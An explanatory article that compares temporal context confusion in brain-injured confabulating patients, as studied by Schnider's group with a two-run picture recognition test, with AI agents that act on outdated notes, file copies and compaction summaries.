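# Taking the past for the present: temporal context confusion in confabulating patients and in AI agents with outdated memories

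## Patients who live in an earlier time, and agents that rely on old records

Temporal context confusion is the mistake of treating a memory from an earlier context as if it belonged to the current one. The term comes from research on amnesia. Armin Schnider, a neurologist at the University Hospitals of Geneva, applies it to a small group of patients who, after damage to the front of the brain, act on old memories as if they described the present. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, can make a mistake that looks similar when they rely on a file, price or task status that they recorded earlier and that is now out of date. Whether the two errors share more than their appearance is an open question, and answering it requires a fairly exact understanding of each.

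### The patients

One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist of 63, believed that she worked at the Geneva hospital where she was a patient after an aneurysm (a weak, bulging spot in an artery) ruptured in her brain. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) reports that she repeatedly left her therapy sessions because she thought she had to see patients. At other times she thought she had to host a formal reception that evening. According to Vice's *What Happens When Your Brain Loses Its Grip on Reality*, which draws on interviews with Schnider and other researchers, she once slapped her husband when she found the refrigerator empty, because she was sure she had bought food for the reception.

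There was no reception, but Schacter and Gaesser (2009) point out in *Memory and Reality*, a review of Schnider's book on confabulation, that the patient had often hosted receptions in earlier years as the wife of a state official. She also falsely complained of a ruptured vessel in her left leg, which they suspect was related to her brain hemorrhage and an earlier operation.

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes another patient with a ruptured aneurysm, a 58-year-old woman. One morning she got up, packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse, saying she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Her son was over 30. She would step into another patient's room and call it her living room, and she walked out of a test session to watch her children, who she thought were playing on the terrace.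 She regularly got upset when people told her that her children were grown up.

A man in hospital in Berne was sure he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

His answer is typical of how these patients treat contrary evidence. They can take it in, sometimes quite intelligently, and still keep the belief. Nahum, Ptak and colleagues (2010) give a transcript of one such case in *Behaviorally spontaneous confabulation in limbic encephalitis*. Their patient was a 38-year-old lawyer with inflammation of the brain regions that serve memory. Schnider, in a white coat, interviewed her in her hospital bedroom, and she told him that they were in court, that she had a divorce case and that he was a judge. When he showed her his badge, she read out "chief physician" and conceded that he was not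 a judge. But the badge also gave his title of professor, and from this she concluded that he was a colleague who was there to assure the quality of her work. Shortly afterwards she was back in the hallway, searching for her law partners.

### The clinical picture

Schnider calls their condition behaviorally spontaneous confabulation, or, in his earlier papers, spontaneous confabulation. The patients give sincere but false accounts of their present situation and act on them. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the syndrome more than a century ago in alcoholic patients. Today doctors see it mostly after aneurysm ruptures, head injuries and encephalitis. Whatever the cause, the damage is in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, or in areas closely connected with it.

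All of the patients are amnesic, meaning they fail to recall what they learned a short while ago. They are also disoriented, meaning they are wrong about the time, the place or their own situation. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) asked 29 amnesic patients 20 questions about things such as their age, the name of the hospital, the reason for their stay and the date. Healthy people answer at least 16 correctly. The ten patients who acted on their confabulations averaged 9.3, while the other amnesic patients averaged 16.6. Some of that gap comes from the definition, since the researchers counted disorientation among the signs of the condition. But the other patients' average shows that even severe memory loss does not by itself make people lose track of where they are.

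Schnider's *Confabulation and Reality Filtering*, a summary of a recent lecture, reports that in most cases patients enact habits from before their illness, such as going to work. Five of the ten confabulators in the 2012 group repeatedly tried to leave the unit for their jobs. One tried to get to the airport to catch a plane, and one woman prepared for dinner guests. One man thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. The confabulations concern the recent past, the present and the near future. General knowledge and memories of the distant past usually stay intact.

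A patient's false reality can change within weeks, so the patients have not simply slipped back to some particular year. The lawyer's legal work gave way to the conviction, for about two weeks, that her brother was waiting to go skiing with her, and then, for a week, that a badminton partner was somewhere in the unit. The material can also be recent. *Reality confusion in spontaneous confabulation* (2005), which Schnider cites for the psychiatrist's case, describes how five minutes of intensive discussion could induce a false reality in the patient. An idea that someone had only just talked about could apparently take the same place in her thinking as decades of receptions. So the essential feature is that the patient takes an idea that does not apply now for one that does. Such ideas mostly come from old habits, perhaps only because those are what people have most of in memory.

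Schnider's group uses the last element, action, as the test for the condition. In the 1996 study, Schnider and colleagues classified 16 amnesic patients and counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if he or she had at some time acted on a self-generated confabulation. Six patients met this criterion. A man who said he was due to give a speech to parliament would qualify only if he took some step towards it, such as packing his suitcase. The criterion requires action because an examiner can never be sure that he or she didn't prompt a story in some way, whereas it is hard to explain why a patient would pack a suitcase unless he believed he was going to give the speech.

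The criterion is strict and probably misses some people. A 53-year-old woman in the same study invented unrealistic plans for her day whenever someone asked, but took no steps to carry them out. The researchers could not tell from her behavior whether she believed what she said, so they put her in the comparison group. But she was paralyzed on her left side, which must have left her fewer ways to act on her plans.

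Most patients recover from spontaneous confabulation. Schnider's group followed eight patients over five years, and seven stopped confabulating and regained their orientation after anywhere from a few weeks to a year, though many remained amnesic.

### Four forms of confabulation

"Confabulation" covers a good deal more than this syndrome, and much of the disagreement among researchers comes from using the word for different things. Schnider distinguishes four forms.

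Intrusions are words that a person recalls in a memory test but that were not on the list. Healthy people make about one per test. A 42-year-old woman in the 1996 study, who had injured her brain in a car accident, made 37. Yet she knew where she was, never confabulated in conversation and never acted on a false belief. The mother with the packed suitcase made no intrusions. If intrusions were a mild form of the same disorder, her score should have been among the highest.

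Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, usually in reply to a question. Earlier authors also called them confabulations "out of embarrassment" because they thought patients used them to hide a gap in memory. Doctors report this form most often, and it seems to have several causes. In the 2012 study, all 19 patients who filled in a confabulation questionnaire gave at least one such answer, including those with normal orientation.

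The psychiatrist, the mother and the lawyer all had behaviorally spontaneous confabulation. Nahum and colleagues treat it as a special case of momentary confabulation, because these patients also say false things in conversation, but with clear signs that they have confused reality. How much a patient talks does not reliably show whether they have the condition. One of the ten spontaneous confabulators in Nahum and colleagues' study gave only one false answer on the questionnaire, and the lawyer mostly answered "I don't know" when the examiners asked about her earlier life.

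Fantastic confabulations are stories that no one could find plausible. They are rare, and occur in severe dementia, psychosis and acute confusion. The 2012 group included one such patient, a 34-year-old man whose brain had lacked oxygen during a cardiac arrest. He said that a helicopter with armed soldiers had landed in his garden to kill him because he was a spy on a mission at the hospital. He mostly stayed in bed, but sometimes he tried to leave the unit without giving a reason, so the researchers could not entirely rule out that he was acting on his story.

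Not everyone accepts this division. In the interviews with Vice, the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman counted two types of confabulation and the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart counted three. The finding that intrusions and acting on false beliefs can each occur without the other matters more than the number of types, because a theory that explains one may not explain the other.

Schnider attributes behaviorally spontaneous confabulation to the failure of a process he calls reality filtering. This process normally signals when a memory does not refer to the present, before the person is conscious of the memory's content. He does not use it to explain intrusions or confabulation in general, and he says that only a relatively small share of the patients who produce momentary confabulations have a deficit in reality filtering. Therefore, only patients who act on a mistaken belief about the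 present are relevant to the comparison with AI agents.

### Living with a patient who is elsewhere

These patients are hard to look after because they try to leave. The lawyer tried so often that the staff gave her a magnetic wristband that locked the doors and elevators as she came near. Arguing with such patients does little good. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a report on a clinical trial, mentions that patients feel strongly that they are right and put up great resistance when others confront them with the truth.

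Schnider advises informing patients about their illness and hospital stay, but not constantly correcting their false ideas. Any cue can call up a memory and prompt an action that does not fit the present, so a long dispute with a mother who thinks she must feed her baby may keep the baby in her mind. She can more easily accept that someone has already fed her child than that the child is over 30. A tax accountant who kept leaving for a business meeting would accept that the meeting had been postponed, but not that he was in hospital with brain damage. Early clinicians gave similar advice and recommended ordinary daily activities over memory drills. No controlled study of rehabilitation existed when Schnider wrote this, so the advice rests on clinical experience and his view of the mechanism.

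He also suggested a booklet in which patients could look up why they were in hospital and what they had been doing. But many patients do not consult it when they need it.

### What an agent is and where it keeps the past

An AI agent depends on written records more than any patient does. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to the text before it. Other software connects the model to tools such as a file reader, a search engine or a payment system. This software sends the model the task and a description of the tools, and the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for its next output. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds.

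A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information. When an agent "remembers" a file, its context contains a copy of the file's contents or a statement about them. If someone changes the file, the context still reflects the old version until the agent reads the file again.

Suppose an agent opens a settings file at nine o'clock and finds a time limit of 30 seconds. At ten, a colleague raises the limit to 60. At eleven, the agent writes new code that assumes the limit is still 30 seconds, because its context contains the nine o'clock version of the file.

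An agent's context fills up quickly. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide published by the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of a research agent that reads eight review articles on aging. The articles total about 329,000 tokens, the words and word fragments in which models process text. Models have a maximum context length, and they become less accurate at retrieving information from the context well before they reach that limit. Developers therefore move material out of the context or shorten it, which gives the agent two more places where it stores records of the past.

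An agent with persistent memory keeps notes or records outside its context and loads or searches them in later sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the company's model, Claude, a directory of files that it can create, read, update and delete. Some agents load their notes without searching for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh context, then loads instructions written by the user and notes that Claude has made from the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both as context, not as enforced configuration. An old note therefore doesn't compel the agent to do anything, but it is in the context before the agent has looked at the current state of the project.

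Suppose a purchasing agent notes on Monday that a supplier sells a sensor for $40. On Thursday the supplier raises the price to $55. On Friday, in a new session, a user asks whether 50 sensors fit a $2,000 budget. The agent finds its note, multiplies $40 by 50 and answers that they fit exactly, but the sensors now cost $2,750.

People have to keep such notes up to date, or get the agent to do it. An Anthropic help page on instruction files recommends reviewing them every quarter and deleting whatever is stale, on the grounds that outdated instructions are worse than none. That is sensible, but a price can change between reviews.

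The other place is the summary produced by compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that Claude writes. In the procedure that He describes, the summary covers the user's messages, the model's own output, the tool results and any earlier summaries, so the agent may eventually be working from a summary of a summary. The summary is meant to keep decisions, key facts and unresolved questions, and it loses detail by design. The time of an observation can get lost this way, so that "the test failed at 9:40" easily becomes "the test fails".

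Suppose an agent starts a large data transfer, and its context is compacted while the transfer is running. The summary contains the line "transfer in progress, wait before starting the analysis". Ten minutes later the transfer fails with an error. The agent keeps waiting, and when the user asks, it reports that the transfer is in progress.

Developers can also remove old tool results without summarizing them. The software replaces each result with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the agent can repeat it if it needs the data. In the standard settings that the guide lists, clearing starts when the context reaches 100,000 tokens and spares the three most recent tool uses, and compaction starts at 150,000 tokens. Because length triggers both, clearing removes some outdated copies more or less by accident. It can keep a recent copy of a file that has since changed and remove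 an older copy that is still accurate.

The settings file, the price and the transfer are all examples of a stale record, which is a stored statement that was true when someone wrote it but no longer is.

### Two meanings of "confabulation" in AI

Writers on AI already use the word "confabulation" in a different sense, for plausible content that a language model produces with no basis in fact, such as a court decision that no court ever made. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) present several definitions from medicine and computer science, including one from computer science in which the model fills gaps in its information with words that sound plausible. They also note that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "hallucination". Some prefer "confabulation" because it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences. Sui and colleagues see some value in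 the phenomenon because, in three collections of dialogues, the responses with invented content were more like stories than the truthful ones.

Among Schnider's four forms, this usage is closest to momentary confabulation, at least on the old view that patients make up answers to cover a gap in memory. It has little to do with the psychiatrist who leaves to see her patients, because she really had been a psychiatrist and had patients.

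The stale price was likewise once correct, since the supplier did charge $40 when the agent wrote its note. A reader can expose an invented court decision by looking for the source and finding none, but the $40 does have a source in the agent's own note. A reviewer who only compares the agent's answer with its records will therefore miss the error. To find it, someone has to look up today's price.

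## The recognition test that separates confabulating patients from other amnesic patients

Schnider's explanation of spontaneous confabulation is based largely on a picture test of about five minutes that patients take twice. A packed suitcase shows that a patient has taken the past for the present, but not which part of memory has failed.

Schnider and colleagues wanted a task that people can only do if they keep two occasions apart, but that never asks them about time. They chose picture recognition, the easiest memory task they had. They could have taught patients two lists of words some time apart and then asked which list each word came from, but that would require patients to recall when they learned each word. Amnesic patients are bad at recall of any kind, though they might still have some sense of what is recent that they can't put into words.

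### Two runs with the same pictures

The subject watches a series of line drawings on a computer screen. Each drawing appears for two seconds, and the next one follows 0.7 seconds later. For each drawing, the subject answers "Have you already seen precisely this picture in this run?", and the examiner presses the key.

A run has 120 presentations of 80 different drawings. Eight drawings appear six times each and the other 72 appear once, so the right answer is "yes" 40 times and "no" 80 times. A correct "yes" is a hit, and a "yes" to a drawing's first appearance in the run is a false positive. On average, 20 other drawings come between two appearances of the same one, far more than the six or so items people can hold in short-term memory.

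Suppose one of the drawings is a guitar. When it first appears in run 1, the subject has not seen it before and says "no". When it reappears about a minute later, it looks familiar and the subject says "yes". Familiarity is enough to answer correctly in run 1, because a drawing that looks familiar must have appeared earlier in the run.

An hour later, the subject sees the same 80 drawings again in a different order. The examiner tells the subject to forget the earlier test and report only repetitions within the new run. The guitar, like every other drawing, now looks familiar the first time it appears, but the correct answer is "no". To answer correctly, the subject has to sense whether a drawing is familiar from the current run or only from the earlier one.

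In run 2 of the 1996 version, the researchers also changed which drawings were repeated. The eight that had appeared six times in run 1 now appeared only once, and eight that had appeared once were repeated instead. Someone who goes by familiarity alone should find the eight drawings repeated in run 1 especially hard to reject.

Healthy people find the test easy. According to Schnider, adults answer about as quickly in the second run as in the first and make very few errors, and his group struggled to design a version that healthy people did worse on. In *Get real*, Liverani, Freitas and colleagues (2020) gave a children's version with 30 cartoon animals to 22 healthy 10- to 13-year-olds while scanning their brains. The children correctly rejected 96% of first appearances in run 1 and 94% in run 2, but they took about an eighth of a second longer per picture in run 2, so the second run seems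 to require some extra work at that age.

### The 1996 result

All 16 patients in the 1996 study were severely amnesic, and none could recall more than four words of a list after a delay. The six who acted on their confabulations did about as well in run 1 as the other ten, and some patients in both groups scored in the normal range. They could evidently store new pictures, at least for a minute or so.

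Five of the six confabulators took run 2, and all five had a larger increase in false positives than any other amnesic patient or any healthy control. The other amnesic patients did not differ from the controls.

The sample included only five confabulating patients, and the examiners' own observations helped decide who counted as a confabulator. But if test results were unrelated to confabulation, those five would take the top five places among the 15 amnesic patients only about once in 3,000 times.

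Within the confabulating group, the three patients whom the researchers considered the most severe confabulators, among them the mother with the packed suitcase, had the largest increases. A man who only just met the criterion, because he acted on his confabulations very rarely, scored close to the other amnesic patients. The researchers judged severity by clinical impression and did not measure it.

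The sixth confabulator, a 62-year-old woman who had had a small stroke, was no longer available when the researchers devised the second run, but they had tested her with the older method. She learned one list of words two hours before the test and another one hour before it, then saw pairs with one word from each list. She recognized the words when they were mixed with new ones, but she could not tell which word of a pair she had learned first.

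### The temporal context confusion score

Schnider's group summarizes the two runs in a single number, the temporal context confusion score (TCC):

TCC = (false positives in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false positives in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1)

The table works this out for two invented patients.

| Invented patient | Run 1 | Run 2 | TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulating | 32 hits, 4 false positives | 30 hits, 21 false positives | 21/30 − 4/32 = 0.70 − 0.125 = 0.575 |
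| Amnesic, not confabulating | 30 hits, 6 false positives | 28 hits, 7 false positives | 7/28 − 6/30 = 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |

The second patient is slightly worse at recognizing pictures in run 1 but gets a much better score. Subtracting the run 1 ratio removes the errors a patient makes even with no earlier run to confuse with the current one.

The score divides false positives by hits because some people tend to say "yes" when they are unsure. Suppose a third patient has 20 hits and 4 false positives in run 1, then says "yes" more readily in run 2 and has 32 hits and 8 false positives. The false positives double, but the hits also rise, so the score is again only 0.05.

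Nahum and colleagues report that in the group's earlier studies, healthy people and non-confabulating patients scored below 0.3 and spontaneous confabulators scored 0.3 or more. In their own 2012 sample, the confabulators averaged 0.52 and the other amnesic patients 0.18, but the groups overlapped. Going by the test statistic they report, a randomly chosen confabulator would score higher than a randomly chosen patient from the other amnesic group in roughly 88% of cases, compared with 100% in 1996.

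### Disorientation

One simple explanation for disorientation in amnesic patients is that they cannot store new information, such as what day it is or which hospital they are in. Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod tested this explanation in *Disorientation in amnesia* with 21 patients who had severe amnesia. All had been on the ward for at least two weeks, so they had had similar opportunities to learn where they were. Eleven were wrong about time, place and situation, three were wrong only about time, and seven were normally oriented.

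The researchers compared the patients' answers to 20 orientation questions with two results from the picture test. The first, hits minus false positives in run 1, measures how well a patient stores new pictures. The second is the temporal context confusion score. Orientation had a correlation of 0.54 with storage and 0.90 with temporal context confusion. Squaring these correlations shows that storage accounts for about 29% of the variation in orientation between patients, and temporal context confusion for 81%.

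The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from fitted curves, which the researchers chose because they matched the data better than straight lines, and because the 0.90 leaves out three patients who could not do the second run. But the gap is wide, and it appears separately for time, place and situation. Nahum and colleagues later found a correlation of −0.80 between the score and orientation (negative because a high score means more confusion), while storage was not significantly related to orientation in their patients.

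Storage distinguished the amnesic patients from the healthy controls much better than temporal context confusion did. Two patients stored pictures normally but had raised confusion scores, and five had the opposite pattern. So disorientation and poor memory for pictures can each occur without the other.

This would also explain why disoriented patients may answer a question about the date or place correctly in one interview and wrongly in the next. A patient who never stored the hospital's name could only get it right by guessing, but one who stored it along with the names of other places would have trouble picking the one that applies now.

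### Weak new memories or active old ones

The two-run test shows that confabulators mix up the runs, but not why. In the disorientation study, Schnider and colleagues suspected a fault in storage: new information normally stands out in memory, but in these patients it does not, so something from a few minutes ago feels no more current than something from years ago. Alternatively, confabulators may store new information as well as other amnesic patients do, but their old memories, once activated, stay active when they should be suppressed.

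In 1999 Schnider and his colleague Radek Ptak designed a version of the test to decide between these explanations. It had four runs, separated by breaks of one, five and 30 minutes. Each run contained 28 repetitions and 52 first appearances. According to Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, a commentary on the study, six spontaneous confabulators, 12 other amnesic patients and 10 healthy people took part.

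If confabulators register new information too weakly, they should detect fewer repetitions within a run (hits) than other amnesic patients do. If they fail to suppress old memories, they should have about as many hits as other amnesic patients, but their false positives should increase from run to run because each run adds memories that no longer apply in later runs.

The results favored the second explanation. Both groups of patients had fewer hits than the healthy people and did not differ from each other on this measure. But the confabulators' false positives rose steeply from run to run and remained high after the 30-minute break. The other amnesic patients and the healthy people made few false positives, and those came in the second run, only a minute after the first.

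With six confabulators, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in hits. But the other amnesic patients also detected repetitions poorly and didn't show the same rise in false positives, so poor storage alone can't explain that rise.

The patients had formed the interfering memories after their brain injury, in some cases only minutes earlier, and the drawings they remembered had no personal meaning to them. Relias Media reports that the interference was strongest with pictures of real objects but also occurred with meaningless designs. The confusion therefore does not depend on decades of habit, which fits the observation that five minutes of intensive discussion could give the psychiatrist a new false reality.

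### Eight patients over time

If the test measures what has gone wrong in these patients, their scores should return to normal when they stop confabulating. *Recovery from spontaneous confabulations parallels recovery of temporal confusion in memory* (2000) reports the scores of the eight patients whom Schnider's group followed and retested 18 months after the onset of their illness. In the seven who recovered, the temporal context confusion score improved in step with their sense of reality. Scores on the usual tests of memory and executive functions (abilities such as planning and switching between tasks) did not follow the same course.

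The eighth patient had extensive damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the perirhinal cortex, a nearby region involved in memory. More than three years later, this patient was still confabulating and still confused the runs.

How long the others took to stop confabulating depended on the site of the damage. Patients with small lesions limited to the orbitofrontal cortex stopped first and had the best outcome overall. Those with damage to the basal forebrain, just behind it, confabulated for several months and remained amnesic. They are the clearest evidence that a patient can stop confusing the past with the present without recovering normal memory.

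A follow-up like this is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups, because each patient serves as his or her own control. But most patients improve in many ways in the months after a brain injury, and two things that improve together may have different causes. The argument therefore depends on the finding that scores on the other tests did not track recovery.

Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues at King's College London got a different result in *Confabulation: What is associated with its rise and fall?*, which followed patients with brain injuries for nine months. The best predictors of how severely patients confabulated were poor memory, especially of their own lives, and errors on executive tests, particularly when estimating things such as how fast a horse can gallop. Confabulation declined as these problems improved. The two groups' findings are compatible if the London group's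 measure of severity mostly reflected what patients said, since Schnider's group selected patients by what they did. But the London results make it harder to say that ordinary memory and executive problems have no part in recovery.

### Limits of the test

The test doesn't work for patients with extremely severe amnesia, because someone who remembers nothing from the first run has nothing to confuse with the second. Three of the 21 patients in the disorientation study did no better than chance in run 1, so the researchers did not give them run 2.

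Patients just above that level are also a problem, because the score divides false positives by hits. Suppose a patient has 16 hits and 1 false positive in run 1, and 8 hits and 3 false positives in run 2. The score is 3/8 − 1/16, or about 0.31, which is over the threshold. The patient made only two more false positives in run 2, and most of the score comes from the drop in hits.

Forgetting could also make a patient's score misleadingly good. Run 1 only requires patients to remember a drawing for about a minute, but in the two-run version the second run comes an hour later. An amnesic patient who has forgotten the first run by then will make few false positives, even if he cannot keep the runs apart. The 1999 study had a one-minute break between runs, so forgetting is less likely to explain the good scores of non-confabulating patients.

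*The recollection deficit in amnesia* (Ptak, 2026) addresses the point more directly by testing 17 amnesic patients and 20 healthy people under two sets of instructions. In one session, participants were to accept only pictures repeated within the second run. In the other, they were also to accept pictures from the first run. The oriented patients accepted first-run pictures less often when told to reject them, so they must have remembered some of these pictures and been able to exclude them. The disoriented patients accepted first-run pictures about as often under both sets of instructions.

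Ptak's results also suggest that conscious memory may matter more in this kind of task than Schnider proposes. Schnider thinks his task depends on an intuitive sense of what belongs to the present. He distinguishes it from tests in which people have to work out on which earlier occasion they saw something, which he thinks require conscious effort. But when Ptak separated the contributions of familiarity and recollection (conscious memory of the circumstances in which one saw something), familiarity was similar in all groups, and recollection was worse in the disoriented patients than in the oriented ones.

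A change in response strategy can also raise the score. Dividing by hits corrects for a tendency to say "yes" only while the number of hits can still rise. Suppose a patient has 38 hits and 4 false positives in run 1, and then starts saying "yes" whenever he is in doubt. He can gain at most two more hits. If he ends run 2 with 40 hits and 20 false positives, his score is about 0.39, and he looks like a confabulator although he may only have become less careful. The original test has no completely new pictures in run 2 to expose this habit. Ptak's version includes them, and a patient who says "yes" to everything would accept those too.

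The score also works best when the patients being compared are about equally amnesic. For this reason, the 1996 study admitted only patients with very poor recall. All patients in the 2012 study were also severely amnesic, but the confabulators recalled less after a delay than the others, which helped to classify them. Nahum and colleagues cite Gilboa and colleagues (2006) on the score not being entirely reliable on its own, and think differences in the severity of amnesia may explain this.

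The score has little to do with most other forms of confabulation. It did not correlate with intrusions in 1996 or 2012. In 2012 it did correlate with the number of false answers on the confabulation questionnaire, but only for questions about personal experiences, and only when the questionnaire's orientation items were included. How quickly patients could switch between two tasks predicted these answers better. Relias Media mentions another false report that the theory explains poorly. When an examiner pretends to stretch a purple string between his hands and asks whether they can see it, some confabulating patients say that they can. These patients need not be mistaking an earlier string for a present one.

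Patients who fail the test don't all behave the same way. Nahum and colleagues describe occasional patients who don't act on their confabulations, or do so too inconsistently for anyone to notice. A few others are disoriented and behave as if they were not in hospital, but speak so little that no one hears them confabulate.

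## How the orbitofrontal cortex is thought to sort current memories from old ones

The picture test traces spontaneous confabulation to old memories that stay active when the brain should have suppressed them. Schnider's theory of reality filtering also specifies when a healthy brain suppresses these memories, which region does it and what kind of signal it uses. Evidence for the timing comes from electrical recordings in healthy people, and evidence for the region comes from brain damage and scans. The claim about the signal requires the most inference, as it rests on a comparison with animals that stop receiving a reward they expect.

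### The proposed sequence

Suppose the sight of a white coat reminds a retired psychiatrist of her morning consultations. In Schnider's model, nothing at first distinguishes this memory from one that applies today. About 200 to 300 milliseconds later, a signal that depends on the orbitofrontal cortex briefly inhibits the widespread cortical activity that a current memory would produce. At about 400 to 600 milliseconds, she recognizes what the memory is about. Her brain stores it again in a form that marks it as unrelated to the present, and she thinks of the consultations as something she used to do.

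The filter produces a signal only for memories that don't apply now, so when it fails, the patient treats every memory as current. Schnider points out that the patient's behavior will then fit reality only some of the time, depending on what comes to mind. For example, a patient who thinks of lunch at noon will seem quite normal.

Schnider uses this order of events to explain why the patients are so sure of themselves. By the time the psychiatrist is aware of thinking about her consultations, the check is over. If the check failed, the thought reaches her in the same form as a thought about something she really has to do today, and she has no more reason to doubt it than a healthy person has to doubt what day it is. Contrary evidence comes only afterwards, which may be why the lawyer could read Schnider's badge correctly and still fit it into her court case.

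This is plausible, but the patients' conviction does not by itself show that the failed check happens early. Slow processes can also run unnoticed, and a patient might be just as sure if a late check failed.

The second storage of the memory also explains why patients sometimes recall events they have only talked about as if they had lived through them. According to the model, a healthy person's brain marks a daydream when storing it, so the person can easily recognize it as a daydream the next day, but a patient's brain stores it like a real event.

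A faulty inner clock is a less likely explanation. The patients do have trouble telling apart short, overlapping intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds. But people with damage to the basal ganglia or the cerebellum, which help control movement, have similar trouble and do not confuse the past with the present. Schnider leaves open what the patients' trouble with intervals means.

### Electrical recordings

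The evidence on timing comes from healthy people who took versions of the picture test with electrodes on their scalps. The brain's response to a single picture is too small to make out, so researchers average the recordings over many pictures of the same type.

In run 1, the responses to new and repeated pictures differed mainly over the back of the head, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider takes this to be the time of learning and recognition. In run 2, the important pictures are those that appear for the first time in that run, because confabulating patients wrongly accept them. These pictures did not evoke the negative voltage over the front of the head that all other types of picture evoked at 200 to 300 milliseconds. This missing wave is the electrical mark of the filter, and Schnider interprets it as a skipped stage of processing in which large parts of the cortex are normally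 active in synchrony.

Familiarity alone does not easily explain the gap. A picture from the earlier run is more familiar than a new one and probably less familiar than one repeated within the current run, so the response to it should be intermediate, but it differs from all the others.

Further findings suggest that the signal is fairly specific. Schnider reports that it was much clearer when the pictures in the two runs were identical than when they only resembled each other. When people had to notice that a picture merely resembled an earlier one, the signal came at the same time but with the opposite polarity. Liverani and colleagues cite a comparison with source monitoring, working out how or where one acquired a memory. People were slower and made more errors at source monitoring, and the electrical trace was a long positive wave that began only at about 400 milliseconds.

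The recordings show directly that a healthy brain treats these pictures differently within 300 milliseconds. The evidence for where the difference arises is much less direct, because researchers have to estimate the source from voltages on the scalp. The scalp signal could also be a late trace of something that happened earlier in the orbitofrontal cortex. Recordings from healthy people can only show what the filter does when it works, and Schnider's diagram of what goes wrong in the patients is labeled "hypothetical".

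His laboratory has since revised the last step of the sequence. Thézé, Manuel and colleagues (2017), in *Simultaneous Reality Filtering and Encoding of Thoughts*, compared the timing of filtering with that of encoding, the process that stores a new memory. They used the electrical response to a picture shown twice in a row as a separate marker of encoding. This response seems to come from the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus that people need to store new memories.

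Eighteen healthy people took a two-run test in which half of the pictures reappeared immediately and the other half after 8 to 12 other pictures. The encoding signal began on average at 211 milliseconds and peaked at 274. The filtering signal began at 247 and peaked at 308, and both ended at around 330. For most pictures, people pressed the button at about 0.8 seconds, long after both signals had ended. Encoding therefore seems to start about 35 milliseconds before filtering and to overlap with it, whereas the earlier model placed encoding at 400 to 600 milliseconds.

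Thézé and colleagues suggest that the overlap allows the brain to store a thought together with the result of the check. Schnider's explanation of conviction still holds under the revision, because it requires only that filtering come before conscious recognition.

But the argument depends on the marker for encoding, which the researchers themselves call a surrogate. In its favor, electrodes inside the brains of two epilepsy patients confirmed that the signal comes from the hippocampus, and it is weaker in people with more severe amnesia. Still, storing a memory surely takes longer than the tenth of a second that this signal lasts. The two signals also came from different types of picture, so the experiment did not show a single memory going through both processes at once.

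Ptak's finding that disoriented patients have worse recollection than oriented ones is harder to explain with an early filter. According to Thézé and colleagues, the electrical traces of recollection begin no earlier than about 350 milliseconds. If poor recollection contributes to the patients' errors, a process after the filter matters too. A failed filter may also impair the recollection that follows it.

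### Brain damage and brain scans

Schnider superimposed the brain damage of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months. The damage overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, at the rear of the region near the midline. He writes that, excluding dementia and acute confusion, every such patient described up to 2013 with a localized lesion had damage there or in an area directly connected with it. *Selection of Currently Relevant Memories by the Human Posterior Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Schnider, Treyer and Buck, 2000) lists rarer sites, including the hypothalamus and the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibers. Damage to the hippocampus affects how much patients can store, but those who confuse reality may have no damage there or complete damage.

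*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, from a rival group, reports that damage to any of more than 20 brain areas can lead to confabulation. That figure covers false statements of all kinds, not just the syndrome in which patients act on them, so it does not contradict Schnider. But his neat localization does depend on his definition.

An overlap map can also mislead, because many of these patients had a ruptured aneurysm on an artery close to the orbitofrontal cortex, and such a rupture can damage the area whether or not the patient later confabulates. Comparing confabulating patients with other amnesic patients is therefore more informative than the map alone. The amnesic patients who had trouble only with run 1 of the picture test typically had damage in the medial temporal lobe.

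Schnider and colleagues used this contrast to predict activity in healthy brains, and tested the prediction with eight male students. The students took five runs of a harder picture test, with only 90 seconds between runs, and the researchers measured blood flow in the brain during runs 1, 3 and 5. In an easy baseline task, the students watched three pictures and reported immediate repetitions. The medial temporal lobe was more active in run 1 than in the baseline task. In runs 3 and 5 this increase was no longer detectable, and the posterior orbitofrontal cortex was active instead.

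The result matched the prediction, but the statistics were weak. The researchers did not correct for the many places in the brain they compared, arguing that they knew in advance where to look. The active spots in run 3 were not the same as those in run 5. The increase in orbitofrontal activity from run to run was not significant, though it differed significantly from the decline in the medial temporal lobe. That contrast was easier to find because the researchers had picked the spots for being active in particular runs. The students also made fewer than two false positives in 40, even in run 5, which was too few to test whether more orbitofrontal activity went with better performance. Schnider reports that later scans by his group found similar activity with spoken words, so the effect is apparently not limited to pictures.

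The orbitofrontal cortex probably does not mature before the age of 20, but an earlier study that Liverani and colleagues summarize found that children can already filter memories at seven. This ability improves in parallel with their memory up to the age of 11, when it is still below the adult level. The children's filtering scores did not correlate with measures of behavioral inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response, so the filter is probably not just a form of general self-control.

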